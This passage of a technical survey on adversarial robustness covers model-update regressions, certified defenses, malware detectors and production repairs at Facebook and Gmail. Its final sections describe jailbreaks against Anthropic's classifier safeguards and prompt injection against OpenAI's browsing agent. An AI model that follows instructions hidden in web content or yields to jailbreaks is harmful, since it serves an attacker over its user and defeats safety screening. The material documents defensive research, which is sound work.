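These networks also came from different research groups and differed in design and training method. Patching one network might cause fewer flips than replacing it with an unrelated one. The text classifier repaired by hand, for example, had few new weaknesses of this kind.

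### A penalty for losing robustness

Yan and colleagues reduce ordinary negative flips by adding a penalty during training. The penalty grows as the new network's scores move away from the old network's, and is larger for images that the old network classified correctly. On ImageNet, it cut negative flips between two networks of the same design from 6.4 to 2.4 percent, with almost no change in overall accuracy.

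Angioni and colleagues adapted this to robustness. Their method starts with the more robust new network and trains it further on attacks. For an attacked image $x'$ of class $y$, the loss is

$$\gamma\,L\big(f(x'),y\big)+\alpha\,D\big(f(x'),f_{\text{start}}(x')\big)+\beta\,\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_{\text{old}}(x')=y\big]\,D\big(f(x'),f_{\text{old}}(x')\big)$$

The network being trained is $f$, and $f_{\text{start}}$ is the new network before this extra training. $D$ is half the squared distance between two sets of scores. The first term penalizes wrong answers. The second keeps $f$ close to $f_{\text{start}}$ on all inputs, and the third keeps it close to the old network on inputs the old network got right. The three weights add up to 1. In one of the four settings tried, they were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4.

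Angioni and colleagues tested the method on ten updates that improved both accuracy and robustness but made at least 3 percent of images newly vulnerable. The table compares the method with the earlier penalty, used with and without attacks during training. It shows average changes in percentage points relative to simply switching to the new network, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Training method | Ordinary errors | Negative flips | Errors under attack | Robustness negative flips |
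|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of Yan and colleagues, no attacks | −4.62 | −1.58 | +15.14 | +11.05 |
| The same penalty with attacks | −2.59 | −1.12 | +4.38 | +2.16 |
| Method of Angioni and colleagues | −1.62 | −1.00 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The penalty designed for ordinary accuracy badly harmed robustness. In one update, it cut ordinary errors from 12.9 to 5.4 percent but raised errors under attack from 40.7 to 84.1 percent. A designer who checked only for ordinary negative flips would have judged that update a success.

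The new method avoids this damage but hardly reduces robustness negative flips, the problem it was built to address. They fell from an average of 4.93 to 4.75 percent, a drop of about four images in 2,000, and rose in three of the ten updates. Its clearer benefit is fewer ordinary errors with little loss of robustness. Angioni and colleagues acknowledge that it only mitigates the regression.

They also prove that limiting lost robustness doesn't slow learning in principle. With $n$ training examples, the constrained classifier approaches the best one that satisfies the constraint at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution on the available data, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network. It also doesn't show that the best classifier satisfying the constraint performs well. More data won't help if no network in the class can keep all the old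 robustness and add more.

### When two kinds of robustness conflict

Some losses are unavoidable because two kinds of robustness are incompatible. Suppose each email has one strong feature and 100 weak ones. Spam has a value of 1 for the strong feature and 0.1 for each weak one, while legitimate email has −1 and −0.1. One attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.2, and another can shift only one feature, by up to 2.

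A filter that uses only the strong feature withstands the first attacker, who can lower that feature no further than 0.8. The second attacker beats this filter by changing the feature from 1 to −1. A filter that adds up the weak features withstands the second attacker, who can only lower the total from 10 to 8, but the first attacker beats it by lowering the total to −10.

No filter can withstand both attackers. If the first attacker lowers all the weak features of a spam email by 0.2, the result has a strong feature of 1 and weak features of −0.1. The second attacker can produce the same email from a legitimate one by changing its strong feature from −1 to 1. Whichever class the filter gives this email, one of the attackers succeeds. A repair that secures the filter against one attacker on both kinds of email must therefore leave it open to the other.

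In 2019, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proved that such trade-offs exist in a simple statistical model and found similar ones in experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs.

Scionis and colleagues report newer measurements on photographs. For each network, they average the size of the smallest alteration that fools it on each image. The network's score is that average as a percentage of the average they get by using the most resistant network for each image. The table compares two networks of the same design from the same research group. One was trained against changes that could alter each color value only by a limited amount, and the other against changes that kept the image within a limited straight-line distance of the original.

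| How the size of a change is measured | Trained on largest single change | Trained on straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values changed | 23.5 | 50.1 |
| Sum of all changes | 24.2 | 64.1 |
| Straight-line distance | 56.4 | 82.0 |
| Largest single change | 70.7 | 54.5 |

A designer who replaced the second network with the first would gain robustness on the last measure and lose it on the other three. RobustBench's best-known ranking uses the last measure, so it would show only the gain. Scionis and colleagues tested only defended networks, so the comparison doesn't prove that either form of training makes a network weaker than an undefended one.

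Training on several kinds of change at once gave mixed results. A network trained on three kinds ranked third, seventh and fifteenth among the 20 CIFAR-10 networks on the three corresponding measures. The conflict between measures was weaker on ImageNet, where the same three networks ranked in the top four of ten on every measure, so a better network can sometimes improve on all measures at once.

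Robustness to altered images may also conflict with privacy. Among the models Smith and colleagues retested, those that were harder to fool tended to reveal more about the faces in their training data. An earlier formula predicted this leakage from a model's ordinary and robust accuracy, but seemed to fail for newer defenses. With the stronger attacks and a different classifier to judge the reconstructions, the formula's fit rose from 0.32 to 0.74 on a scale up to 1. Robust networks may leak more because they rely more on features people can see, which an attacker also needs to reconstruct a face. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a practical defense can protect the training data without giving up robustness.

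## Proofs about a single classifier

Many of the retested defenses failed because a new attack found alterations that earlier attacks had missed. A certificate is a proof that no alteration in a stated set changes the classifier's answer on a given input, so it also covers future attacks that use alterations in that set.

For a filter that adds up weights, the proof takes one line. The three-word filter with even weights gives a spam email 3.5 points, and hiding one word removes only 2, so the filter still catches it. Deep networks need more elaborate methods, most of which guarantee less robustness than the network actually has.

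### What a certificate adds to a test

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no alteration in the set changes the label. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. Accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be lower than certified accuracy, because no attack can succeed on an input that has a correct proof.

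Attacks and proofs together give a lower and an upper bound on a classifier's robust risk. Suppose an attack makes a classifier fail on 30 of 100 images, and a designer can certify correct answers on another 55. The other 15 are undecided, so the robust risk on these images is between 30 and 45 percent. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which always determine whether an input is safe, from conservative ones, which sometimes fail to certify a safe input. In 2019 no exact method worked on networks beyond a moderate size.

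After a change to the classifier, a computer can calculate new certificates without help, which isn't possible with adaptive attacks.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues turn any classifier into one that comes with certificates:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every feature of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise level.
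2. Run the original classifier on all the copies.
3. Answer with the class that gets the most votes.
4. Calculate from the votes how far an attacker can move the input without changing the answer.

The distance in the last step is the radius

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $p_A$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading class and $p_B$ is the probability for the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity has a 90 percent chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its average, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28.

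With a noise level of 0.5, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64, measured as straight-line distance with color values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker could use up this distance by changing one color value by 163 of 255 levels, 100 values by 16 levels each, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by about 3 levels each.

The proof works because moving the input slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds overlap. With two classes, Cohen and colleagues ask which classifier would lose the most votes, given only that the leading class gets a share of at least $p_A$ at the original input. It turns out to be one that cuts the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's movement. For that worst case, a move of length $d$ leaves the leading class with a share of

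$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, a move of 0.3 reduces the share from 90 to about 75 percent. A move of 0.64 reduces it to 50 percent, and beyond that the answer can change. Any real classifier does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

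The proof assumes nothing about how the original classifier works, so it applies even to very large networks. But nobody can calculate the exact vote shares of such a network. In their main experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and another 100,000 to find a cautious lower estimate of its share. If that estimate wasn't above one half, the procedure gave no certificate. The chance of certifying too large a radius was at most 0.1 percent per input.

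Certifying one ImageNet photograph this way took 110 seconds. Answering without a certificate needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100 of them. With so few copies, however, an attacker can make the procedure abstain frequently, even within the certified radius, by moving an image until the vote is nearly tied. The guarantee against wrong answers therefore doesn't ensure that legitimate users get an answer.

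### Choosing the noise

The original classifier has to recognize noisy images, which ordinary training doesn't teach it, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. Later researchers instead put a denoiser, a program that removes noise, in front of an existing classifier. The proof still holds because it treats the denoiser and the classifier as one function.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that such denoisers misestimate the noise and return pictures that differ from the originals, with larger differences at higher noise levels. They searched for the noise that causes the most harmful errors and trained the classifier on the results, which raised certified accuracy on three image collections. This is adversarial training again, but here it only has to widen the majority in the vote. If it misses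 some cases, the certified radius shrinks but the guarantee stays valid.

More noise allows a larger certified radius but causes more mistakes on ordinary images. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) let a second network choose the noise level for each image. An attacker could invalidate the proof by altering the image to change the noise level, so Sun et al. smooth the second network too and certify only the smaller of the two radii. A proof checker has verified their theorems, which rules out mistakes in the mathematics but not in the program that draws the noise.

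### Networks with a bounded rate of change

A different route is to build a network whose output can't change quickly. If the score changes by at most $K$ for each unit of distance the input moves, and the classifier decides by whether the score $f(x)$ is positive, then no attacker can change the answer within a distance of

$$R=\frac{|f(x)|}{K}$$

$K$ is a Lipschitz constant. With a score of 2 and $K = 1$, the radius is 2. This certificate involves no sampling, so it can't be wrong because of an unlucky draw.

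It is hard to find a good value for $K$. Multiplying the layers' bounds gives a valid one, but ten layers that each stretch distances by up to 1.5 give a bound of about 58, which reduces the radius to about 0.03. The network's output may change much more slowly than this bound allows, because the layers needn't all stretch the same direction.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this in *LipNeXt* by using layers that rotate the data without stretching it. To combine information from different parts of an image, their network shifts some of the features to neighboring positions. They proved that such shifts are the only filters in the simple family they considered that preserve all distances. The overall bound is then 1, however many layers the network has. Their largest network has two billion weights, while most earlier ones of this kind had at most 32 million.

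A third family of methods tracks the range of values that each layer can produce when the input varies within the set. If the correct class still has the highest score in every case, the input is safe. These methods usually need special training and a lot of memory.

### How much the proofs cover

The table gives some of the strongest recent results for the first two approaches. Hu and colleagues trained the bounded-rate networks. Sun and colleagues measured all the smoothed classifiers, including earlier methods they used for comparison.

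| Images | Method | Radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | bounded-rate network | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | same network | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | smoothing, noise level 0.25 | 0.5 | 86.6% | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | smoothing, noise level 0.5 | 1.0 | 73.5% | 28.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | smoothing, noise chosen for each image | 1.75 | 70.5% | 8.8% |
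| ImageNet | bounded-rate network | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | bounded-rate network trained for a larger radius | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | smoothing, noise level 0.5 | 1.0 | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet | smoothing, several noise levels | 2.0 | 75.0% | 25.2% |

At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as the bounded-rate network and is also far more accurate on unattacked images, but it takes more computing time. Even on CIFAR-10's small images, certifying one input with 10,000 noisy copies took Sun and colleagues 14 seconds with a single noise level and 23 seconds with their own method. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speedup from replacing much of the sampling with calculation. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent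 Spaces* (2026) describes another fast method, but on ImageNet the slower classifiers with denoisers still certify more images.

The radii are small. The 81.7 percent in the first row is for a radius of 0.14, which covers a change of less than one level in every color value at once. The best adversarially trained network keeps 73.7 percent under AutoAttack, in a test that allows changes of eight levels. Changing all 3,072 values by eight levels moves the picture a distance of 1.74, and the smoothed classifier that covers this distance has a certified accuracy of 8.8 percent.

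That comparison somewhat understates certificates, because a radius of 1.74 also covers many alterations outside the AutoAttack test, such as a drastic change to a few pixels. A proof for the eight-level set alone has fewer alterations to rule out and can cover more images. Still, designers who want a guarantee have to give up a lot of measured robustness.

### Malware detectors that padding can't fool

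Small radii suit images better than malware, where an attacker can add as much harmless code as they like. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, covered this case by requiring the classifier $f$ to be monotone:

$$x_i\leq x'_i\ \text{for every feature } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x)\leq f(x')$$

The classifier outputs 1 for malware and 0 for a benign program. If every feature records something that an attacker can add but not easily remove, the attacker cannot make a detected program undetected by padding it. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole classifier.

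The four-word spam filter becomes monotone if the designer sets the weights of "meeting" and "agenda" to zero. Adding these words then doesn't change an email's score. But the spammer can still misspell "pills", and the filter can no longer count office words in favor of a legitimate email.

The harder part of the work was choosing the features. Incer and colleagues went through 13 categories from an earlier detector of Windows malware and asked which changes an attacker could make cheaply without breaking the program. They kept eight, some of them only after changes:

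- Adding a call to a library function is easy, but removing one the malware uses is not. They kept these features, and merged two ways of loading the same library because an attacker can easily swap one for the other.
- Attackers can easily switch between packers, tools that hide a program's contents. The detector therefore records only whether a program uses any packer.
- Removing a digital signature is easy, while getting one from a trusted company is hard. They reversed this feature, so that it records a missing signature.
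- Network addresses are easy to change in either direction, so they dropped them.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) generalizes this method. Combining monotone features with a monotone classifier guarantees robustness under the stated threat model. Conversely, every robust classifier is equivalent to a monotone one with suitably processed features. Many common features need such processing. For example, adding one kind of byte lowers the share of all the others in a histogram of byte shares. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the idea to logs of a running program, where each new line can only raise the probability that the program is malicious.

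### What monotone detectors give up

Incer and colleagues trained detectors on programs seen before each of five dates and tested them on programs seen afterward. At a false alarm rate of about 1 percent, the monotone detector caught 61.9 percent of malware on average, compared with 74.6 percent for an ordinary one. The gap ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points. Incer and colleagues call this gap the cost of security, but the ordinary detector had about twice as many features, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the monotone condition.

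They recovered most of the loss by flagging a program if either detector flagged it. With stricter thresholds to keep false alarms at about 1 percent, the combination caught 73 percent of malware. The monotone detector contributed 56 points, which padding can't reduce, and the ordinary detector added 17 points, which an attacker could remove. The combination is worthwhile for the designer, though the monotone detector catches somewhat less malware within it than it did alone.

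Later work on Android gives a cleaner estimate of how much the monotone condition worsens detection. Herzog and colleagues trained their detector with and without the condition, using the same features. The condition lowered the detector's score from 48.1 to 38.4, on a scale up to 100 that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. This is a loss of 20 percent, while older kinds of detector lost between 23 and 65 percent of their score when made monotone.

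The monotone detector still scored 38.4 when an attacker padded every malicious app and both detectors retrained monthly on some of the results. The unconstrained detector fell to 36.7, and to 30.3 when the attacker kept padding until the app also looked too harmless to select for human review. Monotonicity therefore lowers the score by about 10 points without an attack and raises it by between 2 and 8 points under one. An operator who expects little padding might reasonably do without it, or combine both detectors as Incer and colleagues did.

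Part of the loss in accuracy comes from missing information. If a benign app has every feature that the detector can observe in a malicious one, a monotone detector can't flag the malicious app without also flagging the benign one. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affected 32 percent of malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3 percent when it could use every feature.

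Attackers can still look for a way to do the same damage with fewer suspicious features. Incer and colleagues argue that this is difficult, for example because ransomware has to read and write most files on a disk. The theorem doesn't cover this judgment about attackers' effort. The monotone condition also doesn't prevent poisoning.

### Why a certificate may not mean security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, partly because a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of class, not whether the present class is correct. Their example is a useless classifier that gets a certificate on every input because it always picks the same class with 75 percent of the votes. An attacked image can also have a certificate if the attacker has moved it far enough into the region of the wrong class.

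Defenders of certification can answer that certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so a useless classifier scores badly. They can also argue that a certificate is useful when the input's true class is unknown. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, and the image that arrives has a certified radius of 0.64. The original is within that radius, so the attack has not changed the classifier's answer. Cullen and colleagues accept this. But the classifier may have been wrong about the original, and an attacker who can move the image by 2 may obtain a wrong answer with a valid certificate. Some researchers are therefore working on certified detection of altered inputs, as in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

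Cullen and colleagues also object that certificates help attackers, because an attacker who sees the radius can start searching just outside it. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. That seems sensible if the classifier is secret, but under Kerckhoffs' principle the attacker has the classifier and can calculate the radius anyway. In both cases, knowing the radius only helps with attacks outside the certified set, and the guarantee within the set still holds.

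Cullen and colleagues' most practical worry is that the word "guarantee" may lead operators to neglect other protections. They consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, and answer that false confidence could outweigh the benefit. They support this prediction with a comparison to privacy technology, where companies can use formal guarantees as advertising, but offer no measurements of how operators of certified classifiers behave. The worry is a reason to describe certificates carefully, but it doesn't count against the proofs themselves.

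The most important objection for design is that attackers may not stay within the certified set. A small rotation can move a photograph a long way in straight-line distance while hardly changing what a person sees. Even when the certificate covers the right kind of change, its radius may be too small to include every change that people wouldn't notice.

### Choosing what to prove

A designer can check for such a mismatch before trusting a certificate. If an attacker may change each of $d$ features by up to $\varepsilon$, a straight-line radius covers every such attack only if

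$$R\geq\varepsilon\sqrt d$$

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies this check to its own results. The expected attacker could change each feature by 0.05, and covering those changes requires a radius of about 0.19 to 0.26, depending on the collection of network traffic. The reported certified accuracies are for radii of 0.05 and 0.15. The proof is correct, but both radii are too small to cover much of what the attacker could do. The smaller one covers changes of only about 0.01 per feature, a fifth of the attacker's limit.

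Equal limits on every feature also describe many attackers poorly. In malware, credit and spam data, some features depend on others, so an attacker can't change them independently. *Adversarial robustness with nonuniform perturbations* shapes the set of allowed alterations using the correlations and importance of features in real data. Adversarial training on these alterations made classifiers more robust to real attacks than training on uniform ones. The tests don't certify this robustness, but the method shows a way to choose a set worth certifying.

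A PDF file is organized as a tree of objects, and *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) builds its set of alterations using a distance between such trees. This was partly to keep the set narrow, because training a detector to withstand too many alterations makes it block legitimate files. The resulting classifiers were also harder to evade for attackers who went outside the certified set. This is the best answer to the complaint that real attackers ignore the set, but it was found by attacking the classifiers and doesn't follow from the proof.

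Evidence about real attackers can also correct a proof's assumptions about what they can do. Incer and colleagues assumed that malware authors couldn't obtain a trusted company's signature. Microsoft reports that attackers have impersonated legitimate businesses to get trusted signing certificates, and that several malware families abuse such certificates to avoid detection. Incer and colleagues accept only well-known signers with a clean record, which would exclude many of these impostors, but their guarantee fails against anyone who obtains an accepted signature. Microsoft's monotone models ignore signatures altogether, so they withstand this attack but lose a useful sign that a program is legitimate.

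## Systems in use: what operators do once a weakness is known

A certificate covers only alterations described in advance. Operators of large services also face attacks that nobody described, and they usually have to respond during the attack. In *Facebook Immune System*, Stein, Chen and Mangla explained how Facebook did this in 2011, when its system checked 25 billion user actions a day for spam, phishing and other abuse.

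### Responding within hours

Stein and colleagues divide an attack into four phases. At first, nobody has noticed it. Then the operator notices and prepares a response, such as training a new model. Next, the response works and the attacker hasn't yet found out. Finally, the attacker looks for a way around it, and the cycle starts again. The attacker gains most before the response arrives, so the operator tries to respond quickly and then to make the response hard to notice and hard to evade. For example, Facebook would let a suspected phisher keep seeing their own messages while hiding them from everyone else.

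In one phishing campaign, attackers sent messages from hijacked accounts, collected the passwords of people who followed the links, and used those people's accounts to send more. The campaign grew rapidly until the system detected it in the eighth hour and began blocking messages and returning accounts to their owners. When attacks grow this fast, using a mediocre classifier immediately can be better than waiting a day for a good one. Stein and colleagues would rather accept a false-positive rate of 2 percent when an attack affects 1,000 users than wait a day for a rate of 1 percent, by which time the attack affects 100,000.

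Facebook's engineers once had to change, review and test code, then copy it to thousands of machines, before a classifier could use a new feature. They replaced this process with a small programming language for defining features, and classifiers could then load new features and models without restarting. During an attack, some models could receive new training data every second or more often.

They also chose features by how hard they would be for an attacker to change. Early phishers used predictable subject lines, which were easy to filter, so they began adding punctuation and images. Facebook then relied more on users' spam reports and on the network addresses the messages came from. Text is easy to change, but to vary their addresses the phishers had to route their traffic through networks of hijacked computers. That ended this attack, but other phishers later used such networks routinely,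 so the repair made attacks harder but did not prevent them.

A later Facebook classifier, described in *Deep Entity Classification*, judges an account partly by the properties and behavior of the accounts it is connected to, directly or indirectly. A spammer can easily edit a fake profile but has less control over the accounts connected to it. Facebook estimated that the classifier reduced the number of abusive accounts by 27 percent beyond what its other systems caught.

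Facebook tests whether a classifier works on real attackers by not acting on its decisions for a small group of users. For example, if the classifier flags a friend request as unwanted, the system still delivers it to these users and records whether they reject it. This avoids having to simulate an attacker, but it leaves some users unprotected and only checks the cases that the classifier flagged.

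### What attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly use simple tactics against systems that use machine learning, and that security teams have therefore given research on adversarial defenses a low priority. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence that any involved adversarial examples.

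Apruzzese and colleagues also examined data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, so experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training set. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks known for decades.

A phishing page that fooled the detector completely would not be in this sample, because the detector would have been confident in its wrong answer. The data therefore cover borderline cases, not the methods of the most successful attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't prove real attackers never use gradients. Still, the finding affects what a designer should fix first. A detector that fails on pages unlike its training data probably needs newer and more varied data before it needs robustness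 to tiny alterations.

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) gives more weight to signs that phishers adapt to detectors. A page that copies a bank's website exactly is easy to detect by visual similarity, and many real phishing pages differ slightly from the sites they imitate. These attackers, too, seem to rely on their knowledge of phishing rather than methods from research papers.

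Researchers often measure how demanding an attack is by the number of queries it sends to the classifier. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their expertise, so their attacks mainly took working time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. A designer who reads that a countermeasure doubles the number of queries therefore learns little about whether it would deter anyone.

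### A repair at Gmail

Google has published an unusually complete account of a repair. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Gmail's attachment scanning. Gmail first checks a file for the signatures of known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner for that type. One of the programs that identify file types is Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file.

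Google had released Magika to the public with the same parameters that Gmail used, so anyone could work out an attack on their own computer. Changing 13 bytes of a file, without damaging it, was enough to make Magika misidentify its type in 90 percent of cases. With Gmail's permission, Nasr and colleagues sent a malicious PDF to a second account of their own. They had to get past some other checks, but they didn't have to fool Gmail's PDF scanner because the file never reached the scanner.

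They tried several standard repairs, assuming that Google would keep the new parameters secret and that the attacker would train substitute models to practice on:

- Retraining Magika from a different random start reduced the success of ten-byte attacks from 90 to 35 percent. But an attacker who trained more substitutes and fooled them all at once did almost as well as before.
- Reading different parts of the file also helped at first. With enough substitutes, the attacker's success rate rose above 90 percent again.
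- Adversarial training against ten-byte changes lowered ordinary accuracy from 99 to 97 percent, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90 percent. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had covered succeeded nearly every time.

Even a small loss of accuracy affects many people when a service scans billions of emails, so Nasr and colleagues did not pursue adversarial training further. They instead scrambled each file's bytes with a secret key before passing them to the network, and trained it on files scrambled the same way. The scrambling is a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. More rounds would hide more from the attacker but would also make the files harder for the network to recognize.

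An attacker can train substitute models on files scrambled with other keys, but attacks that work on these rarely work on the real model. In the tests, an attacker with 512 substitutes needed to change 50 bytes to succeed even 20 percent of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

This repair relies on the one kind of secret that Kerckhoffs' principle allows, a small key that the operator can easily replace. It doesn't make the network robust against someone who obtains the key and the parameters. An attacker with a large budget can also search for a successful alteration by sending many files through the live system. Changing many bytes at random sometimes works too. The number of changed bytes is a weak measure of security because malware authors can change as many as they like if the program still runs.

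Nasr and colleagues accept these limits because they wanted the file-type classifier to stop being the weakest part of the system. That is a much lower standard than low robust risk, but it may be more useful to an operator. Releasing the model had given attackers an easy way in, and the repair removed that advantage with almost no downside for users.

### Screening what a language model reads and writes

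Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons, but some prompts, called jailbreaks, get around this training. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added two classifiers to Claude, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway.

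The designers begin with written rules, called a constitution, that list permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of each kind, and the designers use software to translate and rephrase them. They also give a language model descriptions of known jailbreaks and have it generate new attacks, which they add to the training data. If testing reveals a gap in the rules, the designers can add a category and generate examples for it.

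Anthropic then invited 405 outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them took an active part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a programming error in the surrounding system, which needed an ordinary software fix and no retraining.

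On a sample of prompts from the contest, attacks succeeded about 14 percent of the time against the model's own training alone, 2 percent with the input classifier added, and 0.5 percent with both classifiers. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable in practice.

To reduce false refusals, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of harmless categories, varied the training data more and reset the thresholds. They also built the classifiers from a smaller model to save computation. A version trained to block information about chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 percent. In an automated test using jailbreak techniques absent from its training, it blocked more than 95 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model without classifiers. A version that covered the prototype's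 wider range of weapons refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

The contest participants had attacked only the prototype, so the 95 percent figure was measured against a fixed set of attacks. Adaptive attackers might do better.

### Four versions of the same safeguard

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers at Anthropic, in further testing, found weaknesses that came from judging the input and the answer separately. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

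This classifier cost 50 percent more to run, so its operators put a cheaper one in front of it. The cheaper classifier checks all traffic and passes whatever looks suspicious to the second one. It can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm only triggers a second check. In this version, about 10 percent of traffic went on to the second classifier.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. For one publicly available model with 27 billion weights, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

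The probe has to judge an answer while it is still incomplete, but each training label describes a whole exchange. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same sentence, ordinary training pushes the probe toward a probability of 50 percent on that sentence, even though there is nothing wrong with it. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the loss at each token $t$ by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

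where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight depends on the score. With $\tau = 1$ and scores of −2, 0 and 3 at three points in an answer, the third point gets about 95 percent of the weight and the first less than 1 percent. The probe can then treat a harmless beginning as harmless without being penalized for what follows, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer is penalized heavily.

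When the probe's score is high enough, the second classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The table compares the four versions. A high-risk failure is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Computing cost relative to the first | High-risk failures found | Attempts | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
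|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and answer | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, beginning with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and easy to measure. The gain in robustness is less certain because there were so few failures. If the last version failed as often as the first, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, and one or none would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time. Together, the three later versions had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that reading the input and the answer together helped, but doesn't show which of the three is the most robust. The versions also guarded different models, and the test questions and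 payments changed over time.

Paid contestants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without a probe, but experts outside that program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The contestants also found none for the last version in an estimated 1,736 hours, though outside experts might still find one.

Average refusal rates can also hide higher rates for particular users. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals rose more for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A chemist may therefore have harmless requests refused much more often than the average of 0.05 percent.

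### Retraining an agent against its own failures

A language model that browses the web for its user faces a different attack, called prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in a webpage, email or document so that the model follows them instead of the user's. The model has to tell its user's instructions apart from text it is only supposed to read.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company looks for such weaknesses in its Atlas browser's agent. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker, which learns from its own successes and failures. According to company statements quoted by ITPro, OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed against the agent. TechInformed reported that the company released a retrained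 model and tighter safeguards in December 2025, after its internal tests uncovered a new class of attacks.

This is adversarial training on a product already in use, and it has the same weakness as in the Go experiments. The agent learns from attacks that the automated attacker can find, but an outsider may find a different kind. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and the company compares it to scams, which people also keep reinventing. OpenAI hopes to find new attacks and defend against them before anyone uses them.

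### Whether anyone can measure progress

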